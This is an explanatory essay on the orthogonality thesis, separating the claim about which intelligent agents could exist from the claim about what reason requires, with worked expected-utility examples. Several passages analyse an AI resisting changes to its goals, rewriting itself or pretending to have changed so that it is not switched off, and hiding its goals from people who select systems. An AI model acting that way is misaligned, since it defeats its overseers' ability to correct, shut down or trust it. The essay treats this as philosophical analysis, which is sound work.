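# Descriptive and normative readings of the orthogonality thesis

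## What the orthogonality thesis says and the two ways of reading it

The orthogonality thesis, a claim in the philosophy of artificial intelligence, holds that almost any level of intelligence can go with almost any ultimate goal. The philosopher Nick Bostrom, then at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, gave the thesis its usual wording in *The Superintelligent Will* (2012): "Intelligence and final goals are orthogonal axes along which possible agents can freely vary." Orthogonal axes stand at right angles, so a position on one does not determine the position on the other. On a graph with intelligence along the bottom and every possible goal up the side, nearly every point would represent an agent that could in principle exist, including highly intelligent agents with silly goals.

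"Nearly" allows for a few exceptions. A very simple system may lack the memory to hold a complicated goal, and a mind that urgently wants to be stupid may not remain intelligent for long. Bostrom treats these as marginal. He also notes that the thesis concerns what is possible and doesn't imply anything about how easily engineers could give a machine any particular goal.

The thesis is widely disputed because it is a premise in the case for AI risk, which holds that highly capable AI could pursue goals that are disastrous for humanity. This case assumes that a superintelligence, an AI vastly superior to humans intellectually, might have morally bad goals. Dung notes in *Is superintelligence necessarily moral?* that some views imply it could not. But much of the dispute is between people who have different claims in mind.

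An agent pursues a final goal for its own sake and an instrumental goal only as a means to something else. The standard example is the paperclip maximiser, an imagined AI whose only final goal is that there be as many paperclips as possible. Its instrumental goals would include getting steel, electricity, money and a good grasp of physics. It would not need curiosity to do physics. The AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky points out in *Orthogonality Thesis*, a reference page on the AI Alignment Forum, that it would do research because it predicted that this would lead to more paperclips, and might pretend to be nice for the same reason.

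Bostrom uses "intelligence" to mean roughly "skill at prediction, planning, and means-ends reasoning in general". This is narrower than the everyday sense, which often suggests wisdom or good judgement. Yudkowsky illustrates how little this skill depends on the goal by imagining aliens who credibly offer a million dollars for every paperclip humans make. People would have no special trouble working out how many paperclips a plan would yield, or looking for a plan that yields more. The paperclip maximiser works on the same two problems, but its goal is the paperclips themselves rather than the money.

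The story explains the definition well but doesn't quite prove the claim. A bribed human still has human motives, whereas an agent that wanted paperclips for their own sake might need a blind spot to keep it from noticing how pointless they are. Yudkowsky accepts that if this blind spot also limited the agent's intelligence, the stronger version of his claim would be false.

### One agent, two questions

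The descriptive reading of the thesis is that agents with almost any final goal can exist and reason well about how to reach it. The normative reading is that there is no final goal that reason requires every agent to have.

Suppose the paperclip maximiser has read all of moral philosophy and can predict exactly what ethicists will say about its plans, but keeps melting down cities for wire. We can ask whether such a machine could exist. This is a question about which minds are possible, and Yudkowsky counts it as computer science. We can also ask whether the machine would be making a mistake of reason by caring only about paperclips, which depends on what there is reason to care about. Two philosophers could agree on every line of the machine's complete blueprint and still disagree about the second question.

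People can combine the answers in any way they like:

| Could it exist? | Would it be making a mistake of reason? | Who might hold this |
|---|---|---|
| Yes | No | Someone who thinks that reason only ever finds means to ends |
| Yes | Yes | Someone who thinks that there are reasons to value human life, and that a brilliant planner could be deaf to them |
| No | Yes | Someone who thinks that any mind so capable would see those reasons and act on them |
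| No | No | Someone who thinks that every powerful AI ends up valuing only its own survival, and that reason has no complaint against either goal |

The last row looks odd, but half of it comes from Yudkowsky, who gives the survival theory as an example of what the thesis rules out. Someone could defend that theory entirely on engineering grounds and have no opinion about reason. The second row matters more in practice. A person who holds that position thinks the paperclip maximiser is deeply irrational but can fear it as much as anyone.

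### Why the two claims get confused

One cause is that the word "rational" can mean two things. In one sense, an agent is rational if its beliefs fit the evidence and its actions serve its ends. In another, an agent is rational if it responds to the reasons that exist, which may include reasons to have some ends and drop others. A general who wins a pointless war through superb planning is rational in the first sense but perhaps not in the second.

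A common argument that a superintelligence would not spend the universe on paperclips relies on two senses of "rational". Its premises are that a superintelligence would be supremely rational and that no supremely rational agent would do such a thing. The first premise is nearly true by definition if "rational" means effective, but the second is plausible only if it means responsive to reasons. The conclusion doesn't follow without a further premise connecting the two senses.

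People also make the same inference in the other direction. They observe that a paperclip maximiser could be perfectly rational, in the sense of being effective, and conclude that its goal is as reasonable as any other. That conclusion also needs its own argument.

The other cause is that people cite David Hume in support of both claims. Bostrom appeals to the Humean theory of motivation, which holds that beliefs alone never move anyone to act and that a desire is also needed. If this is right, it blocks the objection to the descriptive claim that enough intelligence would lead an agent to certain beliefs, such as beliefs about what is good, and that those beliefs would produce matching motives. Bostrom thinks the theory supports the thesis, but that the thesis could hold even if Hume was wrong, for example if a strong enough standing desire could override whatever a belief moved the agent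 to do.

Yudkowsky uses a different passage from Hume, in which Hume complains that writers on morals move from "is" to "ought" without explanation. Yudkowsky draws a modest point from it. People can find out whether the sun is shining without first settling whether they ought to go outside. Similarly, a paperclip maximiser could be excellent at factual questions, including which action leads to the most paperclips, without ever considering what it ought to do.

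Philosophers who hold the normative claim also draw on Hume, for the idea that means and inconsistencies are open to rational criticism but final ends are not, so citing him does little to show which claim a writer is making. In *The Challenge of Value Alignment*, Gabriel and Ghazavi (2021) group Bostrom with Hume because Hume held that instrumental rationality is compatible with any final end. They contrast this view with that of Derek Parfit and Peter Singer, moral philosophers who hoped that the capacity for instrumental reason might lead to moral insight. "Compatible" can mean that skill at choosing means can exist alongside any end, which is the descriptive claim, or that no end is open to rational criticism, which is close to the normative one. Hume held several separate doctrines on this subject, and an argument that relies on one of them does not thereby establish the others.

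### How the question arose

Yudkowsky had been making the descriptive point for some years before Bostrom's paper. His chapter *Artificial Intelligence as a Positive and Negative Factor in Global Risk*, drafted in 2006 and published by Oxford University Press in 2008, describes a mistake he calls the Fallacy of the Giant Cheesecake. Someone reasons that greater intelligence makes larger cheesecakes possible, that a superintelligence could build cheesecakes the size of cities, and that the future will therefore be full of giant cheesecakes. The conclusion doesn't follow unless the superintelligence would also want to build them.

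Yudkowsky finds the same gap in serious arguments for and against building AI. One person says that nobody should build it because it could wipe out humanity, while another says that somebody should because it could save millions of lives with new medicines. Both assume, without saying so, that the AI would decide to do these things. He had a reservation about his own diagnosis, because he considered the division of a mind into capability and motive "a useful slice but an anthropomorphic one", and he preferred to talk about processes that steer the future towards a target.

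The same chapter contains an early version of the reply that a clever enough AI would adopt human values. Pulp magazine covers used to show bug-eyed monsters carrying off women in torn dresses, which assumes that a giant insect would share the artist's tastes. Yudkowsky imagines the artist defending himself by saying that once the alien has met humans, it will realise that soft skin is nicer and re-engineer itself to prefer it. But an alien that likes hard shells has no motive to make that change. Bostrom quoted part of this passage in 2012 when he introduced the thesis.

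Yudkowsky's blog post *The Design Space of Minds-In-General* also argues from numbers. It considers all the minds that a trillion bits or less could specify. There are about 2 to the power of a trillion of them, so a statement of the form "no mind does X" has that many chances to be false. But if something rules X out, adding more candidates doesn't make it possible, just as a longer list of whole numbers will never contain a second even prime. On his later reference page, Yudkowsky concedes that the argument is very generic and would work for any property of a mind. Still, it puts some burden of proof on people who are sure what every AI must want.

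Joshua Fox and Carl Shulman presented *Superintelligence does not imply benevolence* (2010) at a European conference on computing and philosophy. The LessWrong wiki entry *Benevolence*, which JoshuaFox edited, summarizes the reasoning. An AI might treat humans well because cooperation benefits it, but that incentive lasts only while humans are roughly its equals in power and can reward or punish it. It might instead come to value human welfare for its own sake, an idea the entry traces to Immanuel Kant. According to the entry, this is unlikely in a powerful AI because an agent that replaces its goals generally becomes less likely to achieve its current ones.

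The writer Lincoln Cannon (2010) discussed a talk by Fox that October in *Can non-benevolent super-intelligence persist?* He agreed that engineers should deliberately build in benevolence rather than wait for it to emerge, but he doubted some of Fox's reasoning. Fox had used the human treatment of horses to show how little the strong need to care about the weak, and Cannon replied that the animal rights movement was gaining influence. He also observed that natural minds, and even existing programs, have competing goals whose influence shifts with context.

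Another of Cannon's objections shows how easily an argument about machines can turn into one about words. Cannon asks whether an AI could succeed at winning wars or making money if its efforts destroyed the conditions that make wars or money possible, and whether an AI that defeated itself in this way would really be a superintelligence. The first question raises a fair descriptive point, since such an AI would have planned badly by its own standards. The second is about what counts as a superintelligence, and the answer would not make the machine any less dangerous.

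An old disagreement between Hume and Kant underlies all of this. On a Humean view, however intelligent and rational a system is, it can still value anything. On a Kantian view, some values are more rational than others, and a fully rational agent would also be moral. A Kantian might therefore expect machines to become more moral as they become more intelligent. That expectation assumes that intelligence, in the sense of skill at planning, brings with it the kind of rationality Kant had in mind, so it could be wrong even if the Kantian view of reason is right.

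To avoid this problem, Bostrom framed the thesis around intelligence rather than "rationality", which some philosophers use to mean something "normatively thicker". Parfit, for instance, thought certain bare preferences irrational, such as a hedonist's complete indifference to pain on future Tuesdays. Bostrom takes no side on whether the hedonist is irrational and asks only for agreement that he need not be unintelligent.

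He even allows that there may be objective moral facts that motivate anyone who fully comprehends them. The thesis could still be true, he argues, if an agent could be excellent at choosing means while lacking a faculty needed to comprehend those facts fully. He sets the normative question aside because skill at choosing means is the most relevant thing to know when predicting what a system will do.

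Yudkowsky more bluntly describes the thesis on his page as "a descriptive statement about reality, not a normative assertion", and adds that it implies neither moral relativism nor anything in favour of paperclips. If an AI can build Dyson spheres (shells around a star that capture its energy), defining "intelligent" to exclude it doesn't change what it can do.

Bostrom and Yudkowsky's choice of word keeps the normative question out, so a critic might suspect that they have made the thesis true by definition. But the wording doesn't show that someone could build a mind that plans well without moral understanding. Yudkowsky accepts that this must be shown, since he wants the thesis to be true in practice and not just by definition.

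### Questions to put to an argument about the thesis

1. In what sense of "can" does the argument claim that an intelligent agent with a given goal can or cannot exist? Logic allows many things that no engineer could build.
2. If the argument is about reason, what exactly does it take reason to require, and of whom? "Some goals are irrational" and "every rational agent must value human life" are far apart.
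3. Which of the two claims does the case for AI risk use? Refuting a claim that it does not use leaves it standing.
4. If the argument appeals to the is-ought gap, the thesis that no conclusion about what ought to be follows from purely factual premises, how much does the gap prove, and about which claim?
5. If the argument succeeds against the normative claim, what further step would carry it to the descriptive one? Usually the author needs something like the premise that any sufficiently intelligent agent will recognise the reason and act on it.
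6. Is the argument about which agents could exist, or about which ones developers are likely to produce? Gabriel and Ghazavi infer from the thesis that nobody should expect any correlation between a machine's intelligence and its alignment with human values. Bostrom's wording does not support that much. There could be a possible agent at every point on his graph while the machines that people actually build all sit in one corner of it.

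## How to state the descriptive claim precisely

On Bostrom's graph there is a possible agent at nearly every point. With its quantifiers written out, the descriptive claim is:

> For nearly every final goal and nearly every level of intelligence, there is at least one possible agent that has that level of intelligence and pursues that goal for its own sake.

The thesis is that for any goal and any level of intelligence, some possible agent has both, which doesn't imply that every kind of agent could have any goal a designer likes. AIXI is a mathematical description of an ideal agent with unlimited computing power, and AIXI-tl is a version that a computer could in principle run. Yudkowsky points out that AIXI-tl can care only about its own sensory data, such as a reward signal, so it would be hard to make it want enormous diamonds to exist. He doesn't count this against the thesis, because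 some other design might want the diamonds.

Suppose someone builds a brilliant AI that wants only paperclips. This one exception would refute the theory that every intelligent agent values human life, but it wouldn't show that intelligence is compatible with nearly every goal. Paperclips and human happiness might be the only goals a brilliant mind can have. Establishing the broader claim would require a general method for building an intelligent agent with any chosen goal.

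A brilliant AI that is kind to everybody wouldn't refute the descriptive claim, because the claim implies that such an AI can exist. A thousand of them might reflect well on the people who build AIs, but agents with other combinations of intelligence and goals could still be possible. To refute the claim, a critic would have to identify a large class of goals and explain why no intelligent agent could have any of them.

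In *General purpose intelligence* (2012), a draft paper mainly for philosophers, Stuart Armstrong separates two ways of denying the thesis. "Incompleteness" means that no superintelligence designed by humans could have certain goals. "Convergence" means that all such superintelligences would have one of a small set of goals. He thinks incompleteness is enough to contradict the thesis, but that depends on how many goals are missing, since the thesis covers only "nearly every" goal. Anyone who expects intelligence to make machines kind needs convergence to be true and the small set to contain only kind goals.

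### What "nearly" leaves out

Bostrom already allows that a very simple mind may be unable to hold a complicated goal. An objection in the discussion of *Beliefs are chosen to serve goals*, a post on the web forum LessWrong, is that this limit kills the thesis "stone-dead", because some goals don't fit into a simple picture of the world. That seems too strong, since the limit rules out simple minds with elaborate goals but not capable minds with simple goals, such as the paperclip maximiser.

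Armstrong also excludes goals that would cripple any agent, such as one that would take five planets' worth of material to write down or five years to consult each time.

He also excludes all goals that refer to the agent's own intelligence. One example is Bostrom's mind that wants to be stupid, and a less direct one is wanting to impress people who want you to be an idiot. Another is wanting to prove the Gödel sentence of the being you would become if you were smarter, a mathematical statement that the smarter being, by construction, could not prove. Yudkowsky adds goals that require the agent to reason in a particular way, such as making paperclips for some final reason other than valuing paperclips. All these goals mention the agent's own mind. A goal that is only about paperclips, or only about hospital patients, doesn't raise the problem.

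### The same forecasts with a different goal

A small calculation shows why many people find the claim plausible. A policy is a plan of action, and a utility function gives every outcome a score. To find a policy's expected utility, an agent multiplies the score of each possible outcome by its probability under that policy and adds up the results:

EU(policy) = Σ P(outcome | policy) × U(outcome)

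P contains the agent's forecasts, and U contains its goal. Suppose an AI controls a stock of steel, can build either a paperclip factory or a hospital, and makes these forecasts:

| Policy | What happens | Probability | Paperclips made | Patients treated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Factory | It runs well | 0.8 | 10,000,000 | 100 |
| Factory | It keeps breaking down | 0.2 | 1,000,000 | 100 |
| Hospital | It opens on time | 0.9 | 20,000 | 5,000 |
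| Hospital | It opens late | 0.1 | 20,000 | 2,000 |

(The factory has a first-aid room, and the hospital makes some paperclips for its files.)

Changing the AI's utility function can change what it builds without changing any forecast in the table. If utility is the number of paperclips, the factory scores 0.8 × 10,000,000 + 0.2 × 1,000,000 = 8,200,000 and the hospital scores 20,000, so the AI builds the factory. If utility is the number of patients treated, the factory scores 100 and the hospital scores 0.9 × 5,000 + 0.1 × 2,000 = 4,700, so the AI builds the hospital.

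Better forecasts don't make the two agents agree. If the AI learns that the factory has a 50% chance of breaking down, the factory's expected output falls to 5,500,000 paperclips, still far more than 20,000. Only information about paperclips could change the paperclip agent's choice. If the factory's expected output fell below 20,000, the agent would build the hospital for the sake of the files. *An AGI Modifying Its Utility Function in Violation of the Orthogonality Thesis* (Miller, Yampolskiy and Häggström, 2020) makes the same point with an imagined person who can argue for their life before such an AI turns them into paperclips. The person could correct the AI's arithmetic, but otherwise the only argument that would help is that sparing them leads to more paperclips.

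Someone designed the agent in this example with separate components for its forecasts and its goal, so the goal can change while the forecasts stay the same. This shows that the combination is coherent. But a trained neural network has no line of code that reads "maximise paperclips", so we can't assume that its beliefs and goals are as easy to separate.

### Six grades of strength

"An agent with this goal can exist" could mean several things, some much harder to establish than others.

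| Grade | What the claim is | Evidence it needs |
|---|---|---|
| Logically possible | There is no contradiction in a highly intelligent agent with this goal | A consistent description of one, even with unlimited computing power |
| Constructible | Somebody could build one with the matter, time and computing power that our universe offers | A design that runs on limited resources, or an existing mind close enough to copy and modify |
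| No harder to build than the goal is to pursue | Wanting the goal adds no difficulty beyond that of working out how to achieve it | A comparison across many goals that finds no extra cost or defect for the odd ones |
| Reflectively stable | The agent keeps the goal after examining it and being able to change it | Models or experiments in which agents could rewrite themselves but keep goals of many kinds |
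| Reachable by actual training | The methods that developers use can produce one | Trained systems whose goals researchers can identify and that keep those goals in new situations |
| Likely | Developers will probably produce one | Facts about what developers want, how often training misses its target and which systems survive |

Bostrom says "in principle", so he claims little more than the top row of the table. Yudkowsky claims more in what he calls the strong form, that an agent is "as tractable as the goal". He adds that the agent need have no odd defects in its ability to reflect, so his strong form already includes part of reflective stability. The table's claims also aren't strictly ordered by strength. Training might produce an agent whose goal doesn't survive the first time the agent thinks about it, so the goal would be reachable but not stable.

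Evidence for a weak grade of the claim gives little support to a much stronger one. A shuffled pack of cards can come out in perfect order, and laying the cards out that way by hand is no harder than laying them out in any other specified order, but nobody should expect a shuffle to produce it. *A tale of 2.5 orthogonality theses*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, accuses people who worry about AI of defending the claim that hostile superintelligence is theoretically possible and then talking as if they had shown that intelligence and motivation have almost no relationship. Whether or not that is fair to any particular writer, readers can check an argument for this mistake by identifying which row of the table it actually supports.

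### From ideal agents to machines people could build

Armstrong argues for the descriptive claim in three steps, starting with ideal agents. He says that AIXI works with any utility function, which would make the claim trivially true for ideal agents. But a commenter pointed out that AIXI maximises only a reward signal that arrives through its senses, so nobody can simply plug in "paperclips in the world". Armstrong replied that he would see what he could rescue. The difference matters in practice because an agent rewarded for a high reading on its paperclip counter could tamper with the counter.

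AIXI also needs unlimited computing power. To get to agents that could exist in our universe, Armstrong imagines an AIXI-like agent with some goal designing a smaller AI to achieve that goal here. If the designer can succeed, the smaller AI can exist, even if nobody ever builds it. According to Armstrong, anyone who denies this for a given goal must believe that a human society that badly wanted to build such an AI would fail, even with a million years and huge resources. They must also believe that every alien society would fail, and that no training or evolutionary pressure could produce such an AI.

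The list shows how much a critic is claiming, but it isn't a proof. An ideal designer would certainly find the best available agent for the goal, but the two sides disagree about whether that agent would be highly intelligent.

Armstrong's second step is about human-level AI, where he can use real minds as examples. If any human has ever had a particular goal, it seems reasonable to think an AI could have it too, if only because an AI could be a digital copy of that person's brain. Human goals already vary widely, and Armstrong mentions saints, serial killers, firefighters and conceptual artists. Engineers might widen the range by editing a copy. For example, they could copy the brain of a charity worker obsessed with saving the lives of people she never meets, then replace "saving lives" with "maximising paperclips".

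He also considers a person with a gun to their head, who will put great effort and skill into almost any task. The gun changes what they are trying to do but doesn't make them less intelligent. A designer could build the same arrangement into one program, in which a simple component measures progress towards some goal and punishes a clever component if there isn't enough. This should work for any goal that is easy to check. It is less clear that the program as a whole has the goal in the sense that matters, since the clever component still aims only to survive and would fool the checker to do so.

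The third step is superhuman AI, where Armstrong thinks the thesis is most vulnerable because some process has to produce such an AI and that process might favour certain goals. His main reply is that people or machines with a goal have good reason to pass it on to the AI they build, but if convergence is true, they will fail even if they expect convergence and take precautions. He also asks why all their failures would lead to the same few goals, when accidents and faulty engineering could just as well produce a wider variety.

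Another of his arguments uses an Oracle, a superintelligent AI that accurately answers questions about the world. Somebody could connect an Oracle to a human-level AI with any goal. In the steel example, the Oracle would fill in the table and the other AI would choose according to the column it cared about. Someone who denies that a superintelligent system could have a particular goal therefore has to deny that anyone could build an Oracle. That is a substantial claim, although it is uncertain whether anyone can build such a powerful forecaster without it acquiring goals of its own.

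The best objection in the comments is that an AI might need philosophical ability to improve itself beyond some point, and that ability might lead it to decide that one particular goal is right. Armstrong asked why anyone would believe this about philosophical ability but not mathematical ability. The commenter answered that philosophers dislike arbitrariness and might come to see every goal except, say, pleasure as arbitrary. Another commenter replied that avoiding arbitrary beliefs helps an agent achieve its goal, but avoiding arbitrary goals doesn't. That seems right for an agent with a definite goal, but less convincing for one like a human being, who is often unsure what their goals are and does philosophy partly to find out.

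Armstrong doesn't claim that all goals are equally likely. He expects the thesis to narrow as people learn how AI works. Just before the first human-level systems are built, he expects most of the probability to be on a few goals, which might be the ones the designers wanted or the results of specific mistakes.

### Working for pay and refusing the pill

Yudkowsky also uses his story of aliens who pay for paperclips to support the strong form. He claims that an agent that wants paperclips for their own sake can be at least as good at making them as a person who is paid to do it. Goals that a person couldn't achieve for any salary, such as making the number of apples on a table both even and odd, don't count against the claim.

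The comparison works well for finding a plan. But the paid person never has to ask how to keep wanting paperclips, or how to build a successor that wants them. Yudkowsky accepts that his claim would be in trouble if these questions were especially hard for every goal except kindness to all sapient life.

He argues that they are not especially hard, using a thought experiment about Gandhi. Someone offers Gandhi a pill that would make him want to kill people. Gandhi refuses because he doesn't want people to die and knows that he would probably kill people if he took it.

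Suppose the paperclip agent from the steel example considers rewriting itself to care only about patients. It predicts that it would then build the hospital and make 20,000 paperclips, compared with 8,200,000 if it stays as it is. It judges both futures by its current goal, the number of paperclips, so it refuses. An agent that cares about patients would refuse the opposite change, because it would expect to treat 100 people instead of 4,700. This also gives some hope, since a kind AI would have the same reason to stay kind.

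The argument needs an agent that has a definite goal, understands what changing it would do, and chooses by comparing the results. An agent with vague or conflicting desires may have no settled standard for refusing. The pill must also do nothing except change the goal. If taking it would save a million lives and Gandhi could have someone lock him up first, his present values might give him reason to take it.

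Mathematical models give some support. Yudkowsky cites work on "tiling agents", which can approve successors with the same goals as themselves. By early 2017, researchers had described such agents that could reason about themselves, handle uncertainty about mathematics and keep whatever goals the designer chose. However, the computing time they needed was roughly doubly exponential in the size of the statements they considered. If a statement of size *n* takes 2^(2^*n*) steps, then size 5 takes about 4 billion steps and size 10 takes more steps than there are atoms in the observable universe. The models therefore show that stability is coherent for many goals, but not that it is computationally practical.

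Yudkowsky thinks a critic now has to explain why a faster version would be possible for "protect all sapient life" but impossible for "make paperclips". But he also reports that the alignment researcher Paul Christiano saw a significant probability that only some goals can remain stable in powerful systems with limited computing power. One possible reason is that a system retraining parts of itself can properly supervise only goals about its own sensory data. If only some goals can remain stable, the broad claim about stability is false, but that would be bad news because the goals that don't survive might include the ones that are good for people.

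### When rewriting the goal pays

According to the pill argument, an agent will keep its current goal if doing so serves that goal. Miller and colleagues accept this rule and look for cases in which changing the goal would serve it better.

Suppose the paperclip agent's programmers learn what it wants, and it expects a 90% chance that they will switch it off before it makes anything. Keeping its goal is now worth 0.1 × 8,200,000 = 820,000 paperclips. It could promise to respect their wishes, but they would have no reason to believe it would keep the promise once it was powerful. If it instead rewrites itself in full view to care equally about paperclips and their wishes, they leave it running and it makes 3,000,000 paperclips. The rewrite serves its current goal better, so it goes ahead. The figures are made up, but the story is adapted from the paper's.

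Miller and colleagues give three conditions that most cases of an agent changing its own goal would meet. The agent expects the change to serve its old goal better, it cares how other agents will treat it, and those agents can at least partly see its goal. An AI that quickly became the most powerful thing in its environment would not meet the second condition, so it would keep its goal.

An agent can sometimes gain by changing its own preferences. If two agents must agree on how to split $100 or get nothing, one that has made itself visibly hate receiving less than $80 will probably get $80, unless the other has done the same. An AI might also make itself hate giving in to blackmail, so that blackmailers leave it alone. A paperclip maximiser that expects to meet enemies might even rewrite itself to suffer terribly from the existence of green paperclips, so that its enemies make lots of them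 to hurt it.

These changes can turn out very badly for the original goal. A paperclip maximiser and a thumbtack maximiser might form an alliance and agree to value both products equally. They might then meet a stronger AI that loves thumbtacks, hates paperclips and threatens war unless they adopt its values. If joining it would produce enough extra thumbtacks, they would agree because doing so serves their shared goal, and the original paperclip maximiser would end up wanting no paperclips to exist.

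Miller and colleagues present this as a violation of the orthogonality thesis, since whether an agent sees the advantage of a change depends on how intelligent it is. But they distinguish two versions of the thesis, because Bostrom's sentence also contains a quantifier over environments. The "strong" thesis is that more or less any goal and level of intelligence are compatible in any environment, and the "weak" thesis is that for more or less any such pair there is some environment in which they are compatible. Their cases count only against the strong thesis, since a paperclip maximiser with nobody to bargain with would still be possible.

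The cases also don't show that AI is safe in general. In them, the AI really does come to care about humanity, because that was the best way to avoid being switched off. But it would have served its original goal even better by fooling everyone into thinking it had changed, if it could have.

### Can a mind keep its beliefs and its goals apart?

In *The Obliqueness Thesis* (2024), Jessica Taylor argues that real minds don't divide into a part that forecasts and a part that holds the goal. She rejects both Yudkowsky's strong form of the orthogonality thesis and the opposite view, which she calls diagonality, that final goals tend to converge to a single point as intelligence increases. She thinks becoming smarter tends to change an agent's values without making all agents agree.

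One of Taylor's arguments starts from the fact that an agent states its goals in its own concepts. Someone may want paperclips while thinking of the world as made of ordinary objects, and then learn that it consists of quantum fields. They have to decide which arrangements of fields count as paperclips, and the old goal may not cover every case. MIRI researchers have looked for a general method of translating old goals into new concepts, but Taylor finds the existing solutions unsatisfying. If no good method exists, learning more physics changes what an agent wants as well as what it believes.

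Taylor also thinks that the form of an agent's values depends on its computing power. Nobody can calculate the expected utility of every policy in a complicated world. Less intelligent agents use rules of thumb and have inconsistent preferences, but very intelligent agents would tend to remove the inconsistencies, partly because others could exploit them for money. Similarly, people who think a lot about probability often decide that they have been too cautious when betting. In the comments she gives simpler examples: an animal whose brain is too simple for social life is unlikely to have a social animal's values, and an animal that can't do mathematics won't care about beautiful proofs.

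Another, more technical argument is that the agent in the steel example multiplies probabilities by utilities, so a change in one can cancel a change in the other. Suppose an agent halves the value it gives paperclips if it rains, but also doubles the odds of rain in its forecasts. It will make the same choices as before, so an observer who sees only its choices can't tell which part is belief and which is value. Taylor thinks this makes it less likely that values are independent of intelligence when beliefs are not, though she considers it weaker than her argument about limited computing power. A fairly good reply is that an agent whose forecasts double the odds of rain will be wrong about the weather, and being right about such things is part of what "intelligent" means here.

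A commenter replied that the weak thesis survives these arguments, because an arbitrarily intelligent agent could still have any coherent goal that it stated in concepts close enough to reality. Taylor doesn't really deny this. She rejects diagonality partly because something like a paperclip maximiser seems possible and coherent. She disputes the idea that wanting one adds no difficulty, and the argument about changing concepts is a serious problem for that idea. A designer who wants an AI to keep caring about the same thing through several scientific revolutions may have to solve a problem that someone with another goal could avoid.

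Nobody knows how large the drift would be. Taylor guesses that values are about 3 degrees away from diagonal, so that intelligence almost determines them, but says she isn't sure what this number means. The commenter guesses 60 degrees. The drift also needn't be towards human values, since an AI might revise its idea of a paperclip many times and never start caring about people.

### Competition between agents

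The case against a stable paperclip maximiser would be stronger if goals drifted in a particular direction. *Natural selection defeats the orthogonality thesis*, a LessWrong post, argues that evolution provides one. An AI that spends resources on useless paperclips would lose to one that spends them all on surviving, so giving an AI a goal is "like trying to balance a pencil on its point". Miller and colleagues reach a similar result for a world where AIs have equal technology, a slight disadvantage is fatal, and nobody cooperates to reduce the competition. Each AI would give up nearly all of its original goal to become a more attractive ally or a more frightening enemy.

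The pseudonymous writer lumpenspace developed the idea in *No Strong Orthogonality From Selection Pressure*, a LessWrong post from April 2026. lumpenspace accepts that a brilliant paperclip maximiser is possible and that intelligence does not imply human morality, but disputes that we should expect a system that keeps improving itself to retain a crude goal it picked up in training. lumpenspace argues that among agents competing in rich environments, goals that favour more intelligence and more options should have an advantage.

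The post's title is a little misleading, since Yudkowsky's strong form is about how hard it would be to design an agent with a given goal from scratch. A claim about which agents win a competition belongs in the lower rows of the table. Both could be true, since it could be possible to design an agent that would probably lose to other agents.

A clever paperclip maximiser can avoid wasting resources on paperclips by pursuing computers and research as instrumental goals, like its rivals, and making no paperclips until the competition is over. Lumpenspace grants this but thinks the agent is still at a disadvantage, because it has to keep working out what "paperclip" means as its understanding changes and must resist changes to itself that would make it more competitive.

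That disadvantage matters more the longer the competition lasts. Suppose it leaves the paperclip agent with 1% less after each round of growth than its rival. After 10 rounds the agent has about 90% as much as the rival, and might still win with a little luck. After 1,000 rounds it has less than 0.01% as much. So the argument is much weaker if one AI can end the competition early and prevent others from restarting it. Lumpenspace calls this the real crux, and answers that such an AI would still have to repair itself, control its descendants and prepare for threats it couldn't fully predict. Those tasks would keep the AI thinking hard, but they wouldn't necessarily make it stop wanting paperclips.

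The post also suggests that an AI able to conquer the world would notice that its goal was an accident of training. It probably would, but noticing this would not by itself give it a reason to change the goal. People know that evolution gave them their love for their children, and very few love their children less because of it.

Competition may not favour intelligence, either. One commenter on the post observed that ants thrive with very small minds, and that huge numbers of simple, fast-changing programs might defeat a few brilliant ones. Lumpenspace replied that ants aren't competing with humans for control of the future, and that humans could change the ants' environment faster than ants could adapt. The result also depends on who does the selecting. In the discussion of *Orthogonality is expensive*, another forum post, a commenter suggests that if AI develops slowly and people delete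 systems that misbehave, the pressure might favour friendliness, provided the AI is not deceptive. If it is deceptive, people might select the systems that are best at hiding their goals.

Lumpenspace says the argument would be weaker if increasingly capable models kept their literal training targets through major changes in how they understood the world, or if agents with narrow goals regularly beat agents that aimed at greater intelligence. Testing this requires evidence from trained models. Even if the results supported the argument, the winning agents might be completely indifferent to whether humans survive, since lumpenspace expects them to value intelligence itself.

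## How to state the normative claim precisely

A paperclip maximiser could defeat every rival and still be making a mistake of reason. People who deny that it would be making one may be defending any of these claims:

| Claim | What it amounts to |
|---|---|
| Normative claim | There is no final goal that reason requires every agent to have |
| Permission claim | Reason permits an agent to have any set of final goals, provided the set is consistent |
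| Equal-worth claim | No goal is better than any other |

The permission claim implies the normative claim. Take any goal, such as saving lives. Someone who wants only to collect stamps has a consistent set of goals, and saving lives isn't among them. If reason permits that set, it doesn't require everyone to want to save lives. The same argument works for any other goal that some consistent set leaves out. (Some Kantians think there is a goal that no consistent set can leave out, and they need a separate answer.)

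The normative claim doesn't imply the permission claim. It might be contrary to reason to want someone else's agony for its own sake, while every other goal is optional. There would then be no goal that everyone must have, even though one goal is forbidden.

Neither claim implies that all goals are equally good. Someone can think that curing malaria is far better than collecting stamps and that a person who prefers stamps is selfish rather than irrational. The usual test case is a perfectly coherent Caligula who lives for torturing people. A commenter on the philosophy blog exapologist (2013) reports that the philosopher Sharon Street answers it by suggesting that moral reasons may differ from what a person has reason to do overall. Caligula's goal could then be evil even if he made no mistake in reasoning. So a critic who proves that some goals are better than others has refuted only the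 claim that all goals are equally good.

How much the permission claim permits depends on what counts as "consistent". In *Structural Rationality*, Kiesewetter and Worsnip give an example of inconsistent beliefs, in which someone believes that she is a great cook, that great cooks never overcook eggs, and that she has overcooked the eggs. Goals can also clash, as when someone intends to do two things he believes he can't do together. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Instrumental Rationality* (2013) also lists refusing to intend what you believe you ought to do. By that standard, a paperclip maximiser that believed it ought to save lives would be inconsistent, but it could become consistent by dropping the belief.

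It matters more to say whether "rational" means coherent or responsive to reasons. The encyclopedia describes a madman who wants above all to start a nuclear war. It would be coherent for him to press a button that he knows will start one, even if he has no reason to press it. If "rational" only means "coherent", the permission claim is that coherent goals are coherent, which nobody disputes. The disputed version is that an agent with consistent goals isn't ignoring any reason to have different ones.

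### Pain on Tuesdays

Parfit describes a hedonist who cares about the quality of his future experiences, except those on future Tuesdays. When Tuesday comes, he minds pain as much as anyone. Parfit calls his indifference to future Tuesdays "a bare fact", so it doesn't rest on a strange theory about Tuesdays. Bostrom quotes this passage to distinguish intelligence from rationality.

Suppose the man must choose between an operation on Tuesday, with pain of 9 out of 10, and one on Wednesday, with pain of 1. On Monday he chooses the Tuesday operation. All he can say for this choice is that the worse pain will fall on a Tuesday. Parfit thought this is no reason to prefer it, and that it is irrational to prefer the worse of two pains for no reason.

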